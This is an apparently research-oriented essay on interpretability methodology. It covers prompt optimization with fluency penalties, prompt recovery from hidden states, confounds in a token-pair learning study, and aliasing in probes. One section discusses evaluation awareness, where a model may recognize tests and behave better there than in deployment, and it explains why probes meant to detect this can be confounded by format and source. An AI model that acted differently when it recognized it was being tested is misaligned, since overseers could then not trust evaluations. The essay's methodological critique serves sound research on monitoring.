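When researchers optimize several tokens at once and place no restrictions on them, the result is usually gibberish. For a study of how a model represents ordinary language, such stimuli are risky, because the model may process them in an unusual way. The common remedy is to add a *fluency penalty* to the loss. For a target cosine t, it would give

L = (r − t)² + λc

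where c is the average of −log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) over the tokens of the prompt and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Text that the model finds likely has a low c.

This penalty can easily pull the prompt away from its target, because the squared term is tiny near the midpoint. At the edge of an interval 0.05 wide, the term is 0.025² = 0.000625. With λ = 0.01, a swap that lowers c by 0.1 reduces the penalty by 0.001, which is enough to offset the squared term even slightly outside the interval. A safer approach is to require the cosine to fall within the interval and choose the most fluent prompt that meets this requirement. Many prompts may have a cosine between 0.50 and 0.55, which leaves room to choose a fluent one. There is less room when the goal is to maximize an activation, as in most research on fluency penalties.

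Thompson and colleagues found that no single λ worked for every goal. Their method keeps eight prompts, each with its own λ between 0.1 and 10. In each iteration, it creates 32 variants of every prompt by gradient-guided swaps and selects the best variant for each λ. Every 30 iterations, it discards all but one prompt to escape local minima.

In one test, Thompson and colleagues looked for 12-token prompts that make Pythia-12B predict "dog" as the next token but don't contain the word. They measured success by the logit of "dog" minus the highest logit of any other token, and fluency by *perplexity*, which is e to the power of c. The best logit difference was 1.13 at a perplexity of 94 and 3.59 at a perplexity of 341, which they still consider within the normal range for 12-token passages. Letting perplexity rise to 18,840 made the text far less natural and increased the difference only to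 4.62. The results also varied a lot by chance. In 60 runs for a single neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2.

In other studies, making prompts fluent worsened the results more. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) optimized prompts to act as substitutes for known ones, and found that a fluency penalty reduced the number of strange tokens but made the prompts match the originals less well. Cardoso and colleagues tried four strengths of penalty with GCG, and the stronger ones hindered the search across the whole set of directions. Three raters then judged how clearly the prompts showed what a direction responds to, and a moderate penalty made no significant difference to their ratings.

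In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) compared several methods on a task with a known solution. They told a model that it loved a certain animal and had it write thousands of number sequences. Each method then searched for the instruction under which the model would be most likely to write those sequences. The table shows the average loss on the sequences and the average −log p of the instruction, where lower is better for both.

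| Instruction | Loss on the sequences | −log p of the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| The original | 0.410 | 2.80 |
| None | 0.523 | |
| GCG | 0.470 | 11.70 |
| GCG with fluency penalty | 0.517 | 4.38 |
| Continuous relaxation (GBDA) | 0.452 | 12.93 |
| GBDA with fluency penalty | 0.558 | 4.72 |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 2.46 |

GCG and GBDA both lowered the loss, but with gibberish. The penalty made the text more fluent but removed most or all of the reduction in loss, and GBDA with a penalty did worse than no instruction. Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, avoids this trade-off. It optimizes free vectors, has the model put them into words, and builds the answer sentence by sentence, keeping the versions with the lowest loss. Its instructions named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while those from GCG and GBDA never did.

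Asking the model to put the target into words may not work as well as it did in SALVE, where the ideal solution was a fluent instruction with a clear meaning, because a cosine of 0.525 doesn't correspond to any particular meaning.

### Why text has no exact metamers

The highest similarity to aim for is an identical hidden state. Model metamers come very close to this for images. For text, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts to a standard language model *almost surely* have different hidden states at their last token, meaning that the probability of an exact match is zero. A function is *injective* if it never gives two inputs the same output.

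Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between the last-token states of two prompts as a function of the model's weights. This function is *real-analytic*, a strong form of smoothness, because all the usual components of a language model are. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve drawn on a sheet of paper has no area. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different states. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of giving the two prompts the same state. This probability is still zero after a finite number of gradient descent steps, because those steps can't map a region with volume into a set without volume. The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite, so the result holds for all prompts at once.

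The proof doesn't apply when two tokens have exactly the same embedding, because swapping them changes nothing. It also doesn't cover non-smooth components or weights rounded to a few bits. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore looked for collisions in actual models. They found none among 100,000 prompts (about 5 billion pairs) in any model or layer. They then took the ten prompts with the closest last-token states and added every possible next token to each. They again found no collisions among the resulting pairs, more than 343 billion per model.

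Images differ from prompts here because an image can change continuously, and in more directions than a late layer can represent. The possible prompts are discrete and finite in number, so a space of real numbers has more than enough room to give each one a different representation.

However, the theorem doesn't establish how far apart the representations of different prompts are. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance in the test was 0.001, so the representations of two different prompts can have a cosine similarity very close to 1. Researchers can search for near-matches in text, but they have to decide how similar two representations must be to count as one.

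If every prompt has its own hidden states, it should be possible to recover the prompt from them. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SIPIT, which needs the hidden states at every position in one layer. The first state depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens until one reproduces that state. It keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position. Recovering the prompt from the last state alone is possible in principle, but they leave finding an efficient method to future work.

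SIPIT uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first, which makes its search much faster. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's hidden states in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order was just as accurate but took 3,890 seconds. In a compressed version of Mistral-7B, SIPIT tested an average of only 0.19% of the vocabulary, or about 60 tokens, for each position. Gradients suit this task because the target is a complete hidden state, and its many numbers all help to identify the token, whereas a target cosine is a single number that many tokens may match.

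Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried the same task on GPT-2 with continuous relaxation. They optimized a free vector for each position, then tested the nearest tokens in order of distance. They recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly with up to 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidate tokens, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. Most failures involved common function words, whose embeddings lie close together. SIPIT recovered every prompt in their comparison and was 27 to 47 times faster, because it checks actual tokens throughout the search.

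The algorithm's errors also provide some evidence about near-matches. The wrong tokens it chose were close to the right ones in the embedding table, but they did not come close to reproducing the hidden states. When the algorithm chose the right tokens, the hidden states matched the targets almost to the limit of numerical precision. After a wrong token, the mismatch was clear, and by the end of the prompt the total error was about ten orders of magnitude larger than for a correct recovery.

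An earlier paper, *Masked Mixers for Language Generation and Retrieval* (Badger, 2024), seems to contradict these results. Badger optimized the embeddings of a whole input at once to match a text's activations in the last hidden layer of small transformers, then converted the embeddings to tokens. The tokens recovered little of the original text, and Badger concluded that transformers lose most of the information in their input.

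The theorem suggests a different explanation. Badger's optimizer could move through vectors that don't belong to any token. As with images, very different inputs of this kind may produce nearly the same hidden states. Converting such a vector to a token afterward gives the wrong word, even though the real prompt's hidden states are unique. It may therefore be easy to find near-metamers made of free embeddings, which are not text.

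## How the choice of token pairs changed one study's result

Kolling and colleagues built token pairs to test whether language models follow the nonmonotonic plasticity hypothesis, in which learning makes moderately similar pairs less similar. The main result matched this prediction, but a different choice of pairs gave a different curve.

### Learning a pair from repetition

The model's weights stay fixed in this experiment, so "learning" here means picking up a pattern from the prompt. For a pair (x, y), the prompt is x y x y … x, in which x appears r times. The model has learned the pair if it predicts y as the next token. The usual explanation for this ability is the *induction head*, a circuit of two attention layers. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) describes the circuit as searching the earlier text for a matching pattern and copying the token that followed it.

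The outcome is the change in cosine similarity between the last-layer hidden states of x and y:

ΔS = Sᵣ − S₁

S₁ is the two tokens' cosine at the pair's first appearance, and Sᵣ is their cosine at repetition r. A positive ΔS means the two tokens became more alike. Kolling and colleagues chose the last layer because it affects the model's prediction most directly.

The 17 similarity groups are intervals of S₁. The experiment used 12 pairs per group for each of the six models (Llama 2 7B, three Llama 3 models, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral-7B), or 1,224 pairs in total.

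### Three phases and a U-shaped curve

Llama 2 learned up to 90% of its pairs and the other five models learned all of theirs. Kolling and colleagues used accuracy to divide the repetitions into three phases. In the *encoding* phase, accuracy rose steeply until it reached at least 97% of its peak, which took between three and eight repetitions. In the *consolidation* phase, it stayed within 3% of the peak. In the *forgetting* phase, it dropped by more than 3%. Only two models reached this phase, Llama 2 at 40 repetitions and Mistral at 3,000.

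The effect of repetition on similarity differed between the phases:

| Phase | Low S₁ | Middle S₁ | High S₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | More alike | Little change from 0.65 | Little change |
| Consolidation | Somewhat more alike | Less alike (0.55–0.75) | Little change |
| Forgetting | Much more alike | No significant decrease | Less alike |

The curve is U-shaped only during consolidation. Pairs in the middle range became slightly more alike at first and then less alike as the repetitions continued. Separate plots for the six models show a similar pattern.

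This U differs from the predicted one at both ends. Wammes and colleagues tested a version of the hypothesis in which pairs with little overlap should not change and pairs with strong overlap should become more alike. In the language models, the low-similarity pairs became more alike and the high-similarity pairs hardly changed. Kolling and colleagues describe the hypothesis more loosely, allowing pairs at either end to become more alike or stay the same.

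The statistical tests also support the dip better than the rise after it. Kolling and colleagues tested each of the 17 groups in each phase for a decrease in similarity and corrected for the number of tests. Four neighboring groups showed a significant decrease during consolidation. (An earlier abstract by Kolling and Toneva reported a decrease in the range 0.60 to 0.75 and mentions no correction.) The high-similarity groups did not show a significant decrease, but that may be because their pairs varied widely. To establish a U, researchers also need to compare the high groups directly with the middle ones. Wammes and colleagues made this comparison in their brain data and found that the dip was reliably lower than the point at the highest similarity.

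### Similarity to the rest of the vocabulary

Fixing the similarity between x and y leaves their similarity to everything else free to vary. Kolling and colleagues examined one such variable, which they call *vocabulary interference*. It measures how similar the hidden state of y is to the hidden states of other tokens that could have followed x. They placed each of 1,000 random tokens (t) after x and took the median cosine:

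I(x, y) = medianₜ cos(h(y | x), h(t | x))

Here h(y | x) is the hidden state of y when it follows x. Two pairs can both have an S₁ of 0.8 while one has a median of 0.3 and the other a median of 0.7. In the second pair, y has many close competitors. Kolling and colleagues expected the model to separate x and y more in such cases, to distinguish the learned pair from the alternatives.

The median may also partly reflect something simpler, namely how typical the hidden state of y is. Because the cosines are uncentered, a state close to the average of all hidden states will have a high cosine with almost any alternative, and so high interference.

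The study first divided its original pairs into three equal groups by interference. At every level of interference, low-similarity pairs became more alike and pairs with similarity between 0.6 and 0.7 became less alike. Above 0.7, pairs with low interference tended to become more alike and those with high interference less alike. The average change in the high-similarity groups was close to zero partly because these opposite changes canceled out.

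### Balancing two similarities

Dividing existing pairs into groups doesn't guarantee enough pairs of every kind. If most high-similarity pairs also have high interference, for example, the few exceptions provide little evidence. Kolling and colleagues therefore built a second, larger set of pairs in which the two variables were balanced.

Kolling and colleagues sorted the million pairs formed from the 1,000 random tokens into a grid by similarity and interference. Most pairs had low to middling values of both, so a random sample would have contained few pairs with a high value of either. They therefore counted how many of their original pairs were in each cell and added new ones, aiming for at least ten per cell. The result was close to a crossed design, although a few cells still had fewer than ten.

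During consolidation, the balanced set gave these results:

| S₁ | Low interference | Medium or high interference |
|---|---|---|
| Low | More alike | More alike, but by a smaller amount |
| Middle | Less alike | Less alike, by a larger amount |
| High | Roughly unchanged | Clearly less alike |

At the same initial similarity, pairs with higher interference ended up less alike. The high-similarity pairs stayed near zero only when interference was low. Much of the original U therefore depended on how many high- and low-interference pairs happened to be in the high-similarity groups.

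Kolling and colleagues suggest that two tokens with very different representations can move closer without the model confusing them, whereas tokens that start close together and have many competitors must move apart. The results from the balanced set fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because balancing separates interference from similarity but not from other properties that accompany interference, such as token type.

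When Kolling and colleagues selected pairs for the layer being measured, high-similarity pairs moved apart more in the middle layers than in the late ones. This complicates their proposal that the measured increase in interference with depth is one reason why pairs move apart more in later layers. Interference alone would have produced the opposite pattern.

### Dictionary words and other layers

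Many of the original pairs consist of code and word fragments, such as (Ste, UITableView) in the group from 0.15 to 0.20 and (oldemort, NumberFormatException) in the group from 0.45 to 0.50. Kolling and colleagues repeated the experiment using only tokens that are complete words in WordNet, a lexical database of English. This left about 2,400 tokens in Llama 2, less than a tenth of its usable vocabulary, and 4,800 in Llama-3.2-1B, about half.

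With these words, the change in similarity no longer followed a U shape but declined steadily as the words' initial similarity increased, all the way to the top of the range. The dictionary pairs also had higher interference than the original pairs. Kolling and colleagues conclude that the U shape appears only under certain interference conditions, which agrees with the results from the balanced set.

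The choice of layer had a comparable effect. In Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma 2, Kolling and colleagues searched for new pairs using hidden states from two early layers, two middle layers and two late layers directly before the last one. The models learned the new pairs about as well as the old ones, but the change in similarity mostly declined steadily in the middle and late layers, and tokens in pairs that started with a similarity above 0.7 became clearly less alike. The early layers showed no consistent pattern.

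They also measured the original pairs at earlier layers. In the early and middle layers, the pairs became more alike regardless of their initial similarity. A U-shaped curve appeared only near the end of the network, and its lowest point was not significantly below zero. The finding is therefore specific to pairs chosen and measured at the last layer.

Kolling and colleagues give several reasons for using synthetic pairs in the main experiment. They wanted to study how representations change, not what the tokens mean. Testing the hypothesis requires good coverage of the middle of the range of similarity and interference, but dictionary words are unevenly distributed over that range. The design also follows Wammes and colleagues, who used abstract images partly to avoid participants' existing associations.

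The argument about coverage applies more to interference than to similarity, because Kolling and colleagues print three dictionary pairs for each of the 17 groups in both models. The comparison with abstract images is also loose. Participants had never seen the images, but a language model has usually learned during training where a token such as "UITableView" tends to occur, so a code fragment that looks meaningless to a reader may still have strong associations for the model.

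Kolling and colleagues repeated the main experiment in Llama 2 and Llama-3.2-1B with 100 pairs per group to check that the U was not an accident of small groups. The U appeared again, so it is unlikely to be a chance result from a few unusual pairs. But the larger set came from the same kind of search, so it would share any bias in the pairs that the search tends to find.

### Identical tokens at high similarity

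One such bias comes from starting the search with a token followed by itself. The example pairs that Kolling and colleagues print show how common identical tokens are at each level of similarity:

| S₁ | Printed pairs | Same token twice | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10–0.55 | 162 | 3 | 2% |
| 0.55–0.75 | 72 | 10 | 14% |
| 0.75–0.95 | 72 | 48 | 67% |

The share of pairs with identical tokens jumps roughly where the curve returns to zero. Pairs such as (hotel, hotel) and (bomb, bomb) dominate the high-similarity groups, so those groups differ from the middle ones in repetition as well as similarity. These shares come from the printed examples, which are a quarter of all pairs, and the shares in the full set may differ somewhat.

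An identical pair gives the model no association to learn, because the prompt is just "hotel" repeated and the model only has to continue it. There is also reason to expect the hidden states for identical and different pairs to change differently in the last layer, where the state at each position determines the prediction of the next token. Once the model has learned a pair of different tokens, x and y, the state at x has to produce y and the state at y has to produce x, which may push the two states apart. For an identical pair, both states have to produce the same token.

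Two mathematical results suggest that the states of an identical pair should converge. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) considers prompts that consist of one repeated token, in models that encode position by the most common method, rotating the vectors that attention compares. The hidden states are then the same at every position, so any two have a cosine similarity of 1.

The prompts in the learning experiment begin with a start-of-text marker, which breaks this equality. But Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* that the effect of any fixed opening fades as the token repeats, and the last hidden state approaches the one the token would have alone. Neighboring states therefore approach the same vector, and their cosine approaches 1. An identical pair whose cosine starts at 0.80 could gain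 up to 0.20 this way without any learned association. Yona and colleagues observed the convergence in the first attention layer of Llama 2, using 500 repetitions.

The identical pairs in the experiment may not have had enough repetitions to behave this way, since consolidation begins after only three to eight. Results from the forgetting phase, which has the most repetitions, seem to contradict the prediction. That phase includes only Llama 2 and Mistral, and 16 of their 24 printed pairs above 0.75 are identical, yet high-similarity pairs became less alike on average. Either the identical pairs did not converge, or the other pairs moved apart enough to outweigh their convergence.

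The other stimulus sets don't show how much the identical pairs mattered. The dictionary words produced no U, and none of the printed dictionary pairs are identical, but these words also had higher interference, so either difference could be responsible. The balanced set kept the original pairs, including the identical ones, and any identical pairs among the million new candidates would also tend to have high similarity. Analyzing identical and non-identical pairs separately would show whether the U remains without the identical ones.

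### Selecting pairs on a value that the outcome subtracts

Kolling and colleagues grouped their pairs by initial similarity, S₁, and then measured the change, Sᵣ − S₁, so S₁ is part of both the grouping and the result. This can make the change decline with initial similarity even if learning affects all pairs by the same simple rule.

Suppose the later similarity is always

Sᵣ = 0.3 + 0.5 S₁

The change is then 0.3 − 0.5 S₁:

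| S₁ | Sᵣ | ΔS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.15 |

Dissimilar pairs become more alike and similar pairs become less alike, although no separate mechanism acts on the two kinds of pairs. If Sᵣ = a + b S₁, the change in similarity is a − (1 − b) S₁. When b is below 1, this change declines as S₁ increases, so a difference in initial similarity shrinks over the course of the prompt. A value of b below 1 is plausible here because, after many repetitions, the hidden states also reflect a long context that was absent at the start.

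The problem is well known in medicine. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013) describes trials in which blood pressure drugs seemed to work better in patients with very high initial pressure. The relationship disappeared under a more suitable analysis. One cause is *mathematical coupling*, which occurs when one of two compared variables is part of the other. Another is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of extreme values to be followed by less extreme ones when two measurements are imperfectly correlated.

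Sorting cases into groups does not solve the problem. Lega, Cattaneo and Costantini (2022), in *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level*, simulated test scores for 50 people before and after brain stimulation, using unrelated random numbers for the two scores. They then split the people at the median of the first score. The lower half appeared to improve and the upper half to get worse, each with a p-value of 0.008.

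Regression to the mean requires only an imperfect correlation between two measurements. In medicine, much of it comes from measurement error. A language model with fixed weights has essentially no measurement error, since running the same prompt again gives the same cosine, so the changes from S₁ to Sᵣ are real. But S₁ and Sᵣ come from different contexts, so their correlation can still be imperfect. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke*, which defends the use of change scores, points out that plotting the change against the initial value expresses the same relationship as plotting the later value against it. Subtracting S₁ only changes the line's slope. It remains open whether competing memories are needed to explain a declining line.

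The simple rule can produce the left side of the U, including the increase at low similarity, the decline toward the middle and, depending on a and b, a change below zero there. It can also produce the steady declines seen with dictionary words and in the middle and late layers, and the nearly straight decline during forgetting.

The rule cannot produce the return toward zero above 0.75, because a declining straight line never turns upward. For the change to rise again, the later similarity has to increase faster than the initial one. For example, if ΔS were −0.10 at an S₁ of 0.65 and 0 at 0.90, Sᵣ would rise by 0.35, from 0.55 to 0.90, while S₁ rose by only 0.25.

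The mechanism in the hypothesis could cause such a rise, but so could a changing mix of pairs. In the printed examples, half the pairs with similarities from 0.80 to 0.85 are identical tokens, as are 16 of the 18 from 0.90 to 0.95. If different tokens followed the rule above and identical tokens didn't change, the average change would be about −0.06 in the lower group and −0.02 in the higher one. The curve would turn upward even though no high-similarity pair became more alike. This calculation doesn't reproduce the measured curve, which has its dip at lower similarities, but it shows that the right side of the U doesn't need a special mechanism either.

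Wammes and colleagues largely avoided the subtraction problem because they grouped their pairs by similarity in a vision network and subtracted similarity in the brain. For a language model, one could measure the initial similarity again in another context, such as after an unrelated sentence, then group the pairs by one measurement and subtract the other. Chiolero and colleagues discuss this approach for medical data, where it reduces the bias but does not remove it. It would not fully solve the problem here either, because the two measurements would probably be closely related.

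A more informative control would show the model the same two tokens equally often but in random order, so that neither token reliably predicts the other. Both versions of the prompt would begin and end with x followed by y, which keeps S₁ and the measured positions the same. Identical pairs would have to be left out, since changing their order has no effect. Subtracting the change in the random version from the change in the original one gives

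ΔS(paired) − ΔS(random) = Sᵣ(paired) − Sᵣ(random)

S₁ cancels out, so the comparison no longer contains the value used for selection. If the middle pairs move apart equally in both versions, learning the association isn't the cause. If they move apart more in the paired version, but pairs at both ends of the range don't, the nonmonotonic effect depends on the association.

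## Separating the variable of interest from what varies with it

About a third of the high-similarity pairs that Kolling and colleagues print have two different tokens, so a researcher can still analyze similarity and repetition separately. In many stimulus sets, however, two properties always change together. This is called *aliasing*, and no analysis of the data can separate their effects.

### What aliasing hides

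Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents the difference between a test and ordinary use. Let C (context) be 1 for a test prompt and 0 for a prompt from an ordinary user. Let F (format) be 1 for an exam format, such as multiple choice, and 0 for free text. In the simplest model, the average hidden state is

h(C, F) = m + C·c + F·f

where m is a baseline, c is the vector that a test context adds and f is the vector that an exam format adds. If all the test prompts have an exam format and none of the others do, the researcher observes only m and m + c + f. The difference gives only the sum c + f, and c could be zero.

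A crossed design adds the two missing combinations, whose averages are m + c and m + f. The effect of context is then h(1, 0) − h(0, 0) = c. Four averages also allow a check on whether the effects really add up. If they do, then

h(1, 1) − h(1, 0) − h(0, 1) + h(0, 0) = 0

If this is not zero, the effect of context depends on the format, and the researcher has to report it for each format separately.

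A probe can misclassify prompts even when the model represents context. Suppose the probe's direction is the difference between the two observed averages, c + f, and its threshold is halfway between them. Suppose also that c has length 1, f has length 3, and the two are at right angles. Relative to the baseline, test prompts in exam format score 1² + 3² = 10, so the threshold is 5. An ordinary request in exam format scores 9, so the probe classifies it as a test. A test prompt in free text scores 1, so the probe classifies it as ordinary use. The probe sorts both new kinds of prompt purely by format.

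### Matching, balancing, crossing and adjusting

*Matching* makes two classes alike in some property by choosing which items to keep. For example, a researcher might select test prompts and user prompts so that both have the same distribution of lengths. This fails when the classes don't overlap in that property. If every test prompt is a multiple-choice question and no user prompt is, no selection can match their formats.

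*Balancing* lets the other property vary but makes each of its values equally common in both classes. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) deliberately varied the language, length, tone and type of text in its synthetic training data, then trained probes on one part of the data, such as a single language, and tested them on the others. None of the four properties had a significant effect on accuracy. Such a check covers only the properties someone thought to vary. Balancing properties one at a time can also miss combinations. For example, two classes may contain the same number of short texts and the same number of angry texts, while only one class contains texts that are both.

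*Crossing* adds combinations that are missing from the available data. Researchers often have to write or edit stimuli to get these combinations, which can introduce another difference between the original items and the new ones.

*Statistical adjustment* leaves the stimuli as they are, estimates the effect of the other property and subtracts it, as Di Cicco did with prompt length. Its precision depends on how closely the two properties go together. If C and F have a correlation of r, the variance of the estimate of c is larger than it would be without any correlation by a factor of

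1 / (1 − r²)

The variance inflation factor is about 5 when the correlation between format and context is 0.9, about 50 at 0.99, and infinite at 1, where the two are aliased. Subtracting everything that varies with format would then remove the effect of context too. Adjustment can also fail at lower correlations if it assumes the wrong kind of relationship.

### Does a probe detect a test or an exam format?

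*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It matters for safety because a model that recognizes a test might behave better there than in ordinary use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) looked for this ability in the hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The preferred probe separated test prompts from prompts typical of ordinary use with an AUC of 0.816. Prompt length alone reached 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598, so neither explains the result. But Nguyen and colleagues also noticed that the prompts the probe classified as tests often had more structure, and that it classified users' math questions as test-like when they resembled benchmark problems.

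Devbunova tested the role of format with a two-by-two design in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The usual comparison is between benchmark questions (from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K) and the opening messages of user conversations collected in ShareGPT. Because the user messages were typically less than half as long as the questions, Devbunova sorted the questions into 30 bins by length and drew as many user messages as questions from each bin, which gave 1,076 prompts of each kind.

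Two more sets of prompts filled the missing cells. For deployment prompts in exam format, the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote user messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. For test prompts in free text, Devbunova took the first line of each dialogue in MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations. The table shows the percentage of each set that each of two probes classified as tests. The usual probe was trained only on the first and third rows, and the second on all four.

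| Prompts | Source | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, exam format | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Test, free text | MuTual | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Deployment, free text | ShareGPT | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Deployment, exam format | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The usual probe classified inputs by format in both new cells, as in the example with the vectors of length 1 and 3. These figures come from layer 24, but at every layer Devbunova lists, the probe classified at least 94% of the reformatted user messages as tests. Length matching did not prevent this, because matching one property leaves the others unchanged.

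Devbunova concludes from the second probe's apparent success that it learned context, but it could have learned source instead. All the deployment prompts came from ShareGPT and all the test prompts came from somewhere else, so context was still confounded with source even after it was crossed with format. Results on the held-out prompts could not reveal this problem because those prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts.

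The perfect score on MuTual makes the problem more likely, because a first line of dialogue without its question contains little to suggest a test. The probe may only have learned to recognize lines from MuTual. Devbunova describes the MuTual set as an approximation.

Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for testing safety. Neither collection was in the training data, and both probes classified every prompt as deployment. This is consistent with the probes detecting a prompt's source but doesn't prove it, because a real user could send many of these requests and the model may not represent them as tests. A clearer check would leave entire sources out of training and evaluate the probes on new test and deployment prompts in both formats.

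A later study, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026), separated context from format when building its probe but not when scoring it. The probe was a direction computed from 16 pairs of short prompts, in which the model is talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. The study then tested how well the direction distinguished real user prompts from questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark. The AUC at the best layer was above 0.7 in all six models, but context, source and format vary together in that test. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) shows that surface form largely predicts which prompts belong to the test class in the data used to score such probes, and that a direction built to contain no information about evaluation still recovered much of each published score.

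### Artifacts in stimuli written by language models

Language models can quickly produce the combinations that a crossed design needs, but their texts may contain unintended patterns. Some of DeepSeek-V3's rewrites for Devbunova included an answer, for example in an "Answer:" field that should have been empty or absent. The usual probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94% to 95% afterward.

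Here the artifact hid most of the effect of format instead of exaggerating it, possibly because the probe reads the hidden state at the last token. Benchmark questions end before the answer, so a prompt that ends with one looks different at that position. A researcher who checked only for artifacts that might produce a positive result would have missed this one.

Length often varies with the variable of interest even when nobody intends it to. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) describes a set of generated responses in five grades from cold to warm. The warmest response was longer than the coldest in 79.5% of cases, and the average difference across all cases was 7.7 words. A classifier that used seven surface features, such as word count and punctuation, identified the grade 43.1% of the time, about twice as often as guessing would.

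The same paper recommends testing a dataset with such a classifier before using it. It cites *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo and colleagues, 2026), which audited TruthfulQA. Six features covering length, negation and hedging separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of 0.715, without using the question. Removing the pairs with the strongest cues lowered the AUC to 0.528. But an AUC near 0.5 rules out only the cues the classifier can use, and a language model has access to many more.

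Close matching may not remove the traces of who wrote a text. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared German texts written by people with counterparts written by language models. For newspaper articles, the model had to keep the original's length, number of paragraphs and key facts. Simple classifiers based on words and short word sequences still separated human from AI texts well. If people write the stimuli in one cell and a model writes those in another, authorship becomes a new confound.

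One remedy is to have the same model rewrite the stimuli in every cell, including those that don't need a new format. As a control of this kind, Devbunova also had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the user messages in an academic tone while leaving them as free text. The usual probe classified almost none of these rewrites as tests, so rewriting alone can't explain the 94.5%. The benchmark questions had no such control, so the second probe could still have used authorship to separate the two kinds of prompt in exam format.

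### True statements and likely statements

Aliasing appeared in research on truth before it appeared in research on evaluation awareness. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones using LLaMA 30b's hidden states. Nearly all the training statements were affirmative. The probes correctly classified 81% to 83% of statements about scientific facts, a topic left out of training, depending on the layer, but only 37% to 41% of negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

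A probe that had picked up something unrelated to truth would score about 50% on negated statements. A score well below that suggests the probe picked up a property that accompanies truth in affirmative statements and falsehood in negated ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, examined one such property, the probability of the text. A language model assigns high probability to "France" both after "The city of Paris is in", where it makes the statement true, and after "The city of Paris is not in", where it makes the statement false. The correlation between truth and log-probability was 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones.

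Combining affirmative and negated statements comes close to a crossed design, because both true and false statements can then be likely or unlikely. Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on the combined set generalized better, mainly to negated statements on another topic. They also trained probes on nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. These probes did worse than chance on datasets in which true statements tend to be improbable, so probability alone can't explain the truth probes' results.

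Adding negated statements helped less in Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier experiments, where probes trained with negations from one topic and tested on another reached only 53% to 63% accuracy. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that generalization across negation depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. This fits Marks and Tegmark's finding that probes generalized better in larger models. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler designed a classifier to handle negation, and it separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. Laubrock later found that probes could decode the truth of affirmative and negated statements almost perfectly in all the models tested, although several of the models answered questions about these statements poorly.

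Negation separates truth from probability, but not from some other properties that vary with it. Marks and Tegmark note that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from common belief. Separating those two would require popular misconceptions and obscure facts, which introduce other differences, such as the style of the answers in TruthfulQA.

### Crossing without labels

All these probes learned from examples labeled true or false. *Contrast-consistent search* (CCS) tries to find truth without labels. It turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and first removes the average difference between the two endings from the hidden states. The probe gives the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimizes

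(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second penalizes a probe that answers 0.5 to everything.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that this loss doesn't single out truth. If p⁺ equals any binary property of the question and p⁻ equals its opposite, one is 1 and the other is 0, so both terms are zero. A probe that detects whether a question mentions an animal would therefore have as low a loss as one that detects truth.

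"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" tests what contrast-consistent search (CCS) finds in practice by adding "Banana" to a random half of a set of movie reviews and "Shed" to the other half. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, and many of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. When the prompt instead contained the opinion of a character named Alice, the probes predicted her opinion.

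Farquhar and colleagues assigned the added words to reviews at random, so all four combinations occurred, and a probe trained with labels could have learned either property. Crossing two properties lets a probe separate them, but something still has to specify which one it should find. They conclude that without labels, these methods pick up whichever property is most prominent.

### Lying, complying and playing a role

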